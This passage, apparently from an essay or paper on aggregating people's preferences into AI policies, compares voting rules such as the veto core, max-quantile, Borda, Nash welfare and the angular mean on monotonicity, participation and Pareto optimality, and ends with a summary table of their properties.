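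People often reply that fixed rights should come first. Kizilkaya and Kempe note that constitutional democracies protect people from overly bad outcomes by limiting the majority's authority. Constitutions often do this by listing rights that protect particular interests. A developer could likewise rule out b before asking anyone's preferences. This is mathematically easy for policies. Banning an action in some state is a linear condition, so the remaining policies still form a polytope and the guarantees still apply.

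It is hard to decide which options to ban. People who disagree about a policy often disagree about whether it violates someone's rights, and the veto core can't settle that without giving each side a share of the decision. Banning options can also change how the remaining ones fare, because the veto core depends on the number of options. Still, a ban seems right in clear cases such as b. None of these rules distinguishes an objection to being harmed from an objection to someone else's equal treatment, so that distinction has to come from outside the vote.

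### Gaining support and gaining voters

A rule is monotone if extra support for an option never makes it lose. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that the veto core is monotone on finite lists, and so is veto by consumption, which picks from the core. But the core often contains several options, and choosing among them by majority rule can make the combined rule non-monotone.

Under the second rule, an option can lose because a voter ranks it higher. In an example with nine voters, a, b and c are all in the core, and majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Suppose the rule picks a. One voter who ranked the options c, b, a then moves a above b. Four of the nine voters now rank b last, which is more than a third, so b drops out of the core. A majority prefers c to a, so c wins.

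Voters can also get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Suppose the first of two voters ranks 11 options from a to k, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. Under veto by consumption, the middle option, f, wins. If a third voter joins who ranks f first and otherwise agrees with the first voter, d wins instead. This happens because the third voter helps the first eliminate g to k faster, so the first voter starts vetoing f sooner.

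The veto core as a whole doesn't have this problem on finite lists. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that an option in the core stays there when a voter who ranks it first joins. They leave open whether any rule that picks from the core can meet a stricter condition, voter adaptability, which requires a sole winner to remain the sole winner when such a voter joins.

We can call a rule for choosing policies monotone if it never plays an action less often because a voter has come to value that action more. Max-quantile and Borda both fail this test. Suppose one voter wants only b, and another values a at 1 and c at 0.9. Max-quantile plays a 69% of the time. If the second voter comes to value a at 9, it plays a only 51% of the time. Fewer policies are now close to that voter's ideal, so a policy can rank high for that voter with less of a. Under Borda, the same change reduces how often a is played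 from 91% to 53%.

Participation, which means that a voter never gets a worse result by joining, is easier to guarantee. Summed rewards, Borda, Nash welfare and the angular mean each optimise a total with one term per voter. When someone joins, the result changes only if another policy now has a better total. The old result already had the best total for the other voters, so any improvement must come from the newcomer's own term. Max-quantile also satisfies participation, because it lowers the guaranteed rank only when the newcomer would otherwise fall below it.

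The angular mean, which combines voters' scoring weights, also produces Pareto optimal rankings. Suppose every voter prefers item x to item y, but a scoring vector ranks y higher. Reflecting that vector across the plane on which the two items tie would bring it closer to every voter's vector, so the original vector can't be the angular mean.

The table compares the rules. For the angular mean, the outcome is a ranking of items instead of a policy. "Final step" means choosing the policy with the highest sum of rescaled returns among those that meet the rule's guarantees. A question mark means that no proof or counterexample appears to be known.

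| Property | Summed rewards | Borda | Veto core | Max-quantile | Nash welfare | Angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the cutting algorithm is not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affine invariant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If rescaled | Yes |
| Pareto optimal | Yes | Yes | With the final step | With the final step | Yes | Yes |
| Majority and Condorcet criteria | No | No | No | No | No | No |
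| Larger groups get a stronger guarantee | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in the long run |
| Copies have no effect | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, for copied items |
| Strategy-proof | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Monotone | Yes | No | Yes on finite lists, ? for policies | No | ? | ? |
| Joining never hurts | Yes | Yes | No for veto by consumption, ? for policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
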